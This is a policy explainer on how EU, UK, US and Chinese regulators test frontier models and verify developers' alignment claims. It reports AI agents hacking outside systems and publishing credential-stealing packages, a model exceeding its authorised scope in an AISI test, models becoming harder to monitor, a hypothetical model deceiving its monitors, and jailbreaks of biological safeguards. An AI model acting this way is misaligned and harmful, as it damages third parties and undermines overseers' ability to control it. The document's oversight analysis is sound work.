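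Panel members may find it difficult to get evidence for an alert. A member who wants documents from a developer needs the support of a third of the panel and then the Office's agreement. Only the member leading the task and the contributors, normally three people in all, may read the documents. The Office pays members for tasks it requests, so a member who prepares an alert on their own initiative apparently works unpaid.

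National authorities can also ask the panel for help, for example when their own staff lack the expertise to assess a product. The Office decides whether the request is necessary and whether the panel has time. The Office has a Lead Scientific Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, who helps it test and evaluate models.

### How a case starts

Suppose a company builds an accounting assistant on GPT-6 Astra and finds that it opens files that clients had put off limits. OpenAI advertises Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope, so the company wants the Office to look into the model. The Act gives such a company, which it calls a downstream provider, the right to complain to the Office about the model's developer. Staff at AI companies can use a separate whistleblower tool. The Office's public complaint tool covers AI systems that the Office itself supervises,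 so a client would presumably have to complain to a national authority.

| Step | Trigger | What the provider must supply | The provider's rights | What the Office must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A complaint, incident, alert or the Office's own observations | Reports of serious incidents | No finding against it yet | Whether the fault lies in the model or in a customer's set-up |
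| Technical compliance dialogue | The Office's choice | Whatever it agrees to share | No fine for declining to talk | Whether the explanation is good enough |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A need for information to assess compliance | Documentation and any other necessary information | A stated purpose and deadline | Which records would answer the question, and whether they are complete |
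| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model | Stated reasons, and a chance to object to the experts | Which tests to run and how much they prove |
| Measures (Article 93) | A need to correct a breach or reduce a risk | A correction, a safeguard or the model's withdrawal | A chance to offer commitments, if talks take place | Whether the measure would work |
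| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Access to the file and time to reply | What a careful provider would have done |

To assess the complaint about the accounting assistant, the Office would first have to find out how clear the company's instructions were. Clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's attacks in AISI's scope test, so the behaviour in the complaint might be due as much to the company's instructions as to Astra.

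The Office would then probably talk to OpenAI. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office has held these talks since 2025. The Act also lets it hold a more formal "structured dialogue" before using each of its powers over models, but doesn't require one.

### Requests for information

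Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can formally demand a provider's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A provider may let its lawyers reply but stays responsible for the answer.

The Office could use this power to get evidence the code of practice doesn't require in a model report, such as a monitor's miss rate or what graders saw during training. For the accounting assistant, it could ask for every test, published or not, that OpenAI ran on whether Astra keeps to its scope.

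A formal request also makes it riskier for a developer to exaggerate. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply to the Commission is grounds for a fine under Article 101, while an inflated claim in a system card is not in itself. The Office could therefore formally ask a developer to confirm an important alignment claim from its system card and attach the evidence.

The regulator would still have to notice if something was missing. Investigators of the Hugging Face breach noticed a gap only by tracing a sample of messages back to their source. A regulator that just reads what it is sent could miss a large gap, even if it can impose fines for incomplete answers.

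### Testing the model

*Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. In the second case, the Office can evaluate only models with systemic risk, but it doesn't have to request information first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

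The rules for these evaluations are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They go well beyond black-box testing. The Commission can demand access to:

- the model through a programming interface, with a minimum speed and capacity;
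- source code and model weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the system's internal state, which evaluators may inspect and change while the model runs;
- everything the provider's own employees can use.

Providers may not impose limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work. A developer that could see the tests might train its next model on them. But switching off logging can't stop the model from recognising a test.

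This is far more access than OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. The regulation does not explicitly address whether the Commission could make a developer restore a model it had deactivated and encrypted, as OpenAI said it had done with the main model in that case. The forms of access it lists also do not include training data, reward records or logs of internal use, which the Office would probably have to request under Article 91.

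The European Commission may hire outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use a procedure in the EU's financial rules. It has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate AI agents.

Before appointing experts, the Commission must consider their ties to AI providers, including shared staff or resources and any contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The organisations with the most experience of frontier models often gained it by working with developers. METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic, for example, might count as a contract. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude such organisations, so the Commission can weigh their experience against their independence. A provider can object to an expert, but the objection leads to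 the expert's removal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

In the accounting case, the Office's hardest decision would be which test to trust. OpenAI's and AISI's scope tests of Astra gave opposite results, and neither involved accounting files. The Office would have to build tasks closer to the company's work and run enough of them to estimate a failure rate. Even with access to the weights, it would have no reliable way to tell whether Astra behaves the same outside tests.

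### Corrective measures and fines

*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask providers to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and providers' representatives in the EU. This provision doesn't name Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can ask a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern".

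If OpenAI's written answers convinced the Office that Astra needed stricter monitoring, the Office would still have to evaluate the model before the Commission could formally request that monitoring as a mitigation measure. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, only that the step be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, it lets the Commission take the most drastic measure with less preparation than it needs to request an extra safeguard, although a court would presumably want strong evidence for either.

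During a structured dialogue, OpenAI could avoid a formal request by offering commitments, such as adding a confirmation step before an agent opens restricted files. The Commission can make commitments on systemic risks binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before opening formal proceedings. These measures require both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects and initial evidence of a breach.

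ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for fines: breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. The breach must be intentional or negligent. The same cap applies to all four, although Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for failures to supply information or access. He estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent.

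To fine a provider under these rules, the Commission would have to show that the provider failed in one of its duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Misalignment isn't itself an offence, so a provider that tested carefully might have broken no rule even if it released a badly behaved model. Careless testing could lead to a fine even if the model behaved well.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the Commission's file without redactions, provided they keep it confidential.

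The Commission generally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or model access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. Developers often replace their models within months, so the Commission could impose a fine long after customers had stopped using the model.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests.

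Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogue. It called for those summaries and an account of how the companies comply with copyright law. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

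The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, providers of AI products under the Office's supervision don't have to answer a simple request, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. The rules for models are stricter. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The Commission did not name the companies. A request does not mean that the Commission has found wrongdoing.

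Three days later the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She may have been referring to the August questions on safety, which closely match her description. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the investigation to the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Insufficient voluntary disclosures don't meet the first ground for an evaluation in Article 92, which requires the information from a formal request to be insufficient.

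In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur on what it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices;
- what lay behind reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

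The last question directly concerns an alignment claim. OpenAI has already reported that Astra's monitorability fell, so the Office could ask for the underlying results, including those for unreleased models. The Office would then have to decide how large a fall is acceptable when a company uses the same monitoring to show that its model behaves well.

The Commission may also have to defend its authority over models that aren't yet on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act doesn't cover them. A Commission official told the outlet's source that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped a test and affected the EU market. A developer might therefore not know that the Act covered a test until after the test had gone wrong.

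### Incidents that developers may not have to report

The same uncertainty affects incident reports. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Office, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines these for AI systems, not models. An incident must directly or indirectly lead to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
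- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach fits this list poorly. Only harm to property plausibly applies, and lawyers tend to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice therefore add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. LawAI finds this broader reading convincing because reporting is meant to tell regulators about systemic risks, but neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court.

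The duty to report an incident may also depend on whether the model involved has been released. Most of the agents in the breach used an internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release. Others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks the most natural reading is that Sol's involvement triggered the duty to report, and that the report then had to cover the internal model too. An identical attack by agents using only internal models might not trigger the duty.

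OpenAI told the Office about the Hugging Face incident. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public. But OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

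The definition of a serious incident misses some of the most useful warnings about alignment. A company's discovery that its model had been deceiving its monitors for months would not clearly count unless harm or a security breach followed. LawAI suggests that the Office clarify that the reporting duty covers attacks by a model and near misses that show a material increase in risk. It also suggests extending the duty to internal models with a substantial effect in the EU.

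It also suggests protecting companies from sanctions if they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. This could lead to more reports, but full protection would also cover a company whose negligence had caused the incident. Under LawAI's milder version, the Office would promise more trust to companies that report everything, but could still impose fines.

### Dialogue first or formal powers early

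*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Dialogue has practical advantages, because developers know far more about their models than the Office does and may explain a problem more openly before lawyers get involved. The early briefings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that informal contact produces information. Penalties could also cause political problems. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would face serious consequences.

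Civil society groups wanted the Office to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

Christoph supports this with the EU's experience of the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission acting. He also thinks dialogue is useful if it ends in binding commitments. The comparison is limited because the Commission's platform team had more staff and long experience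 of competition cases.

The Office made formal requests about three weeks after its powers began, sooner than its critics had feared. The disagreement is now about what it should do next. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and market removal. Article 93 strengthens their case, because the Commission can't formally request mitigation of a systemic risk until the Office has evaluated the model. But a rushed, inconclusive evaluation would give a developer an easy defence. A sensible first evaluation might cover a narrow claim about behaviour that current tests can check, rather than whether a model is aligned.

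### Reliance on the developers' own declarations

The November letter also objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. A provider must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The provider also assesses the model's risks and, under the code, can skip outside tests if it judges the model "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A provider that understated its computing power or misreported its test results could therefore avoid some of the scrutiny meant to detect this.

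The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such statements. Part of the legal basis already exists. The panel can issue an alert about a model that seems to meet the conditions for systemic risk, and the Office can then demand records of the computing power used in training. The Office could also ask for the code and data behind test results and repeat a sample of the tests. But each check requires someone to suspect a problem or choose to look for one, and the Office has to choose among dozens of companies.

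Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside developers, which would let officials observe some of this work directly. The teams might learn about internal models and near misses that companies don't have to report. They would probably need either the developers' consent or a change in the law, because Article 92 provides access for a particular evaluation and Articles 91 to 93 don't mention a permanent presence.

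## How the United Kingdom and the United States test models

The British and American governments have no legal power to demand access to models, but their institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, have tested dozens of them. Developers voluntarily share unreleased models with the institutes, which can also test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. The European Commission can demand access by law, but by early December 2026 it had not announced a test of any model.

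### How AISI works

AISI's access starts with agreements between the British government and the companies. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director Adam Beaumont (2025), mentions memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with AISI. A research partnership with Google DeepMind adds shared data and joint publications, partly on monitoring a model's chain of thought. A memorandum of understanding normally records what both sides intend and is not legally enforceable.

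The main benefit is early access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) promises recruits "priority access to top models", but the developer decides how much access to give for each model. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested with the hacking filters off. Anthropic gave AISI no early access to Mythos 5.1.

AISI organises its tests by type of risk, with separate sets for cyberattacks, for chemistry and biology, and for alignment. The alignment set includes the sabotage and scope tests described earlier. AISI also tests how well a developer's safeguards hold up and looks for early signs that a model could copy itself. For a study of how AI persuades people, it recruited more than 76,000 participants. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 models.

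Much of the software is public. AISI's main tool, Inspect, runs evaluations, and related tools cover isolated test environments, hacking exercises and methods for keeping an untrusted agent under control. Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use them. Public tools make it easier for others, such as auditors, to repeat a test, and AISI can release them without releasing every scenario.

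AISI then reports its findings to the developer. When it attacked OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse, it found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, which bypass the safeguards for many different requests. A developer can often fix such a weakness before release by adding a filter or training the model to refuse. A finding about alignment is usually harder to act on, because nobody has a reliable way to remove an unwanted tendency.

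AISI publishes its own studies and a report on trends across models, and developers describe some of its findings in their system cards. The same test can therefore appear in two places with different figures, as the scope test of Astra did.

### What a finding changes

AISI's evidence from that test conflicted with a claim OpenAI made about Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra included AISI's result that the model had attacked outside targets in 12% of runs, though almost never when the instructions were more explicit. OpenAI released Astra with the hacking filters on and advertised it as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope".

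The release was defensible, since the filters would probably have blocked much of what AISI saw. The advertising is harder to defend, because AISI had tested the same kind of behaviour and found many instances of it. OpenAI alone decided how much weight to give the finding. AISI could not have delayed the release, required clearer default instructions or made OpenAI change its announcement.

Findings about safeguards seem to have more effect. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that are classified or that the companies left out.

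### How CAISSI works

In May 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government staff test models before and after release. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration, so it now had relationships with five large American developers. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the new agreements grew out of earlier ones, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

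By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which are useful for testing what a thief or a skilled attacker could get from a model.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which a private evaluator usually can't offer. A tester who knows how a particular weapon works can judge whether a model's advice on it is correct without revealing the answer to the developer. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that works on AI and national security. However, Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use secret knowledge in model tests don't yet exist in usable form.

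Some of the centre's other projects could help auditors more directly. In March it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. It has also drafted advice on automated tests and started an initiative on standards for AI agents. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the news agency AP that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests of an agent that books flights would check only whether it booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

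Little of the known American work concerns alignment. Edwards describes the evaluations as focused on capabilities and risks related to national security, which mostly means cyberattacks and weapons. Such a test can show that a model can break into a power company's network, but not whether it would do so without being asked. The centre has relevant expertise, because its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. It may have run alignment tests that it never published. AISI's published work also leans towards capabilities, but it includes several detailed studies of what models tend to do.

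### CAISSI in 2026

The centre lost two directors during the year. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre had not had a permanent director since. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in.

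In May the announcement of the three new agreements disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times, says White House officials ordered its removal.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for testing advanced models. The order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using this system for mandatory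 licensing.

The order concerns what a model can do in cybersecurity. A developer could complete the whole process without anyone checking whether its model stays within its authority.

About a week later, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times reports that some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. OpenAI publicly asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

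The White House completed the testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

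The government has a reasonable case for keeping the hacking benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on it and attackers could learn what the government worries about. These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use or who the trusted partners are. A company that did badly would struggle to show that the testers had made a mistake.

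The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The article suggests adding research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An extra assessor would slow the process, though these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

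By 12 October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That day CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, citing the news site The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

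In November AP's sources described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports may describe different stages of the same plan. Critics told AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while defenders thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. AP cited no case of an altered finding, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting one because the centre had still not resumed publishing, although the framework was three months old.

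The administration has since turned to the checks that companies arrange themselves. On 3 December, officials agreed on dates with six companies for hiring outside auditors and setting up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn had already asked what role government testing would have if companies also arrange their own evaluations. The administration has not clearly answered him.

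### Bills in Congress

No law defines the centre's duties, which made it easy for the White House to change them. Members of Congress have proposed several remedies, some to protect the centre and others to make tests or audits compulsory.

| Bill | Who would do the checking | Power over a release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISSI, largely as it does now | No new power | The House Science Committee considered it in June 2026 |
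| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private auditors, some with a government licence | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophe | In committee since July; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Developers must generally follow the NSA's recommendations, unless it misses its deadline | In committee since November |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Department of Energy | No release before testing | Proposed in 2025 |

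The AI Security and Innovation Act, the most modest proposal, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding slightly. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority. Transformer argues that legal status would make the centre harder to abolish and might attract better staff.

Legal status would not guarantee independence, though. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another proposal to establish the centre in law, under a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could presumably also dismiss that director, so what happened to Burns could happen again.

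That proposal was part of the Great American AI Act, a broad draft that its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then tried to pass in pieces. The draft would have authorised $100 million for the centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would also have certified the private organisations that audit developers. The FRONTIER Act, which came out of the same draft, gives the job of licensing auditors to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the act's main tools as audits, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and continuing assessments.

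The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies mostly on private checkers, but it would do more to keep alignment claims accurate than the executive order does. A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. It could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement about them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it continued. In the EU, by contrast, an exaggerated system card is not in itself grounds for a fine.

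Developers would also have to report within 72 hours if a model deceived them to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. European law doesn't clearly require a report until harm or a security breach follows. But the American definition of catastrophic risk sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a model that regularly hid small violations might fall outside it.

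The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order in writing, but would need a technical assessment only if they had already published relevant methods.

The American AI Security Act is closer to the compulsory government testing that CAISSI lacks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The bill says much less about alignment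 than the FRONTIER Act does, although the information about training and safety tests could help someone check an alignment claim.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier compulsory scheme in the Senate. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the scheme would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any developer above a set level of computing power.

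None of these bills is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on H.R. 9925 beyond referral to two committees. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to control the committees, but short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

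Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would leave stricter state laws in force, widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, which could make the bill stronger but harder to pass.

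### Deadlines and the tester's capacity

The American AI Security Act gives the government 30 days to review a model and allows one 30-day extension. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model.

Khan made the main objection to such deadlines in June, when OpenAI proposed a similar rule with CAISI as the tester. OpenAI wanted a compulsory evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI ran out of time. Khan concluded that the rule would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models, because a small agency would let models through by being slow.

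Suppose the tester can review two models at a time and each review takes 30 days. If five developers submit models on the same day, the tester finishes two reviews by day 30 and two more by day 60. The fifth review can't start until day 60, when the extended deadline expires, so that developer could release its model without a review. Developers often release models within days of one another, so this could happen without anyone planning it.

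A deadline can also give developers a reason to delay. If a developer takes three weeks to supply logs or fix a broken connection, the tester has three weeks less to find problems. The rules could pause the deadline until the tester has everything it asked for, but a dispute over what it needs would then delay the release.

The opposite rule would keep a model off the market until the tester approves it. Khan notes that Anthropic has proposed something similar, in which the government could block or reverse releases of models that fail its tests. Requiring approval removes the incentive to stall until a deadline passes, but a backlog would also delay safe models, including those that fix faults in earlier ones. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever does it, could slow releases and hold back innovation. A compromise would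 be to allow a restricted release when a review is late, for example to a limited set of customers, until the review is complete.

Money and staff would not solve the problem for alignment. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, one of the four main risks in OpenAI's proposal. With 30 days and enough people, a tester could determine fairly well what a model can do, but not whether it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. A law that treats a completed review as approval could give that model more credibility than the evidence supports.

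### Voluntary testing in the two countries

AISI and CAISSI started with much the same powers, but AISI is now the more useful source for checking alignment claims. It publishes detailed results, including ones that embarrass the developer, such as its tests of Astra, whereas CAISSI stopped publishing assessments in June.

Neither body is independent of its government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, since AISI contributes to the work of regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Close ties to government worry people more in Washington, where the White House has already dismissed a director and stopped publication. AISI also lacks statutory protection, so a future British government could do the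 same.

The American government can stop a model, as it showed in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The department's CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president. There is no record of a similar block in Britain, where AISI reports its findings to developers, who may or may not act on them.

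The main argument for voluntary testing is that much of it has already happened. AISI and CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations before the Commission could legally demand one. An agreement lets testers start as soon as a model is ready, without a formal decision, a consultation or a dispute over experts. Developers may also be more willing to share versions without safeguards, and to explain strange results, if the tester can't fine them. OpenAI's support for CAISI suggests that the company benefits from the tests too, probably through free expert work and some credibility.

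When testing depends on a developer's goodwill, the developer can withhold the model or record that the tester most needs. This happened with Mythos 5.1 even in Britain, where relations are good. The tester also has a reason to soften its criticism, though AISI's publications on Astra and Mythos 5 show little sign of that. Goodwill also gives the public no right to see the results.

Voluntary tests therefore work best for finding problems that the developer also wants to fix, such as a jailbreak. They work less well for settling claims the developer has advertised, because the developer can lose sales if the tester disagrees. A government could keep the voluntary agreements for early testing and add a narrow legal duty for developers to supply evidence for their published claims, similar to what the Commission can demand under Article 91. This would take fewer staff than testing every model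 before release, and developers would not have to wait for permission.

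## How China and South Korea check models, and how countries test jointly

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can keep an AI service from the public until it is satisfied with the service's answers. American lawmakers are still debating such a power. The Chinese rule applies to services open to the public, such as chatbots and image generators. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) describes this system, known as filing, as a form of pre-market approval.

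Filing has become routine. The CAC counted 796 completed filings by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The total had reached 988 by the end of June, according to a commercial guide, AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (2026). About as many services completed filing in those four months as in the first year of the rules.

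### How a filing works

Chinese regulations describe filing only briefly, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the repeated rounds of testing that happen in practice. One of the more detailed accounts comes from a pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. Some details may have changed since then, but the main steps are:

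1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC, which is largely a formality.
2. It assesses its model against the national safety standard, or hires an outside laboratory to do so.
3. It sends the assessment to the provincial CAC office, along with its service agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
4. It opens test accounts so that officials, or possibly their contractors, can question the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again.
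5. The central CAC publishes the successful filing, and the company displays the filing number with its product.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to the central CAC. An app that uses someone else's filed model unchanged needs only a simpler local registration.

Under the 2024 version of the standard, a company's legal representative and the people in charge of its safety and legal assessments must sign an in-house report, which gives them some personal responsibility for it (AGORA's English text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). Almost no companies were hiring outside laboratories in 2024, according to Bit Wise's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*.

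It is hard to tell how strict the system is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings and a company that falls short can keep trying. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. Local governments also have reasons to want more filings, and Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

### The tests in the national standard

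The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is based on the 2024 document TC260-003 and keeps the same pass marks for a model's answers. It isn't legally binding, but Pi and colleagues say it works as the benchmark for filing.

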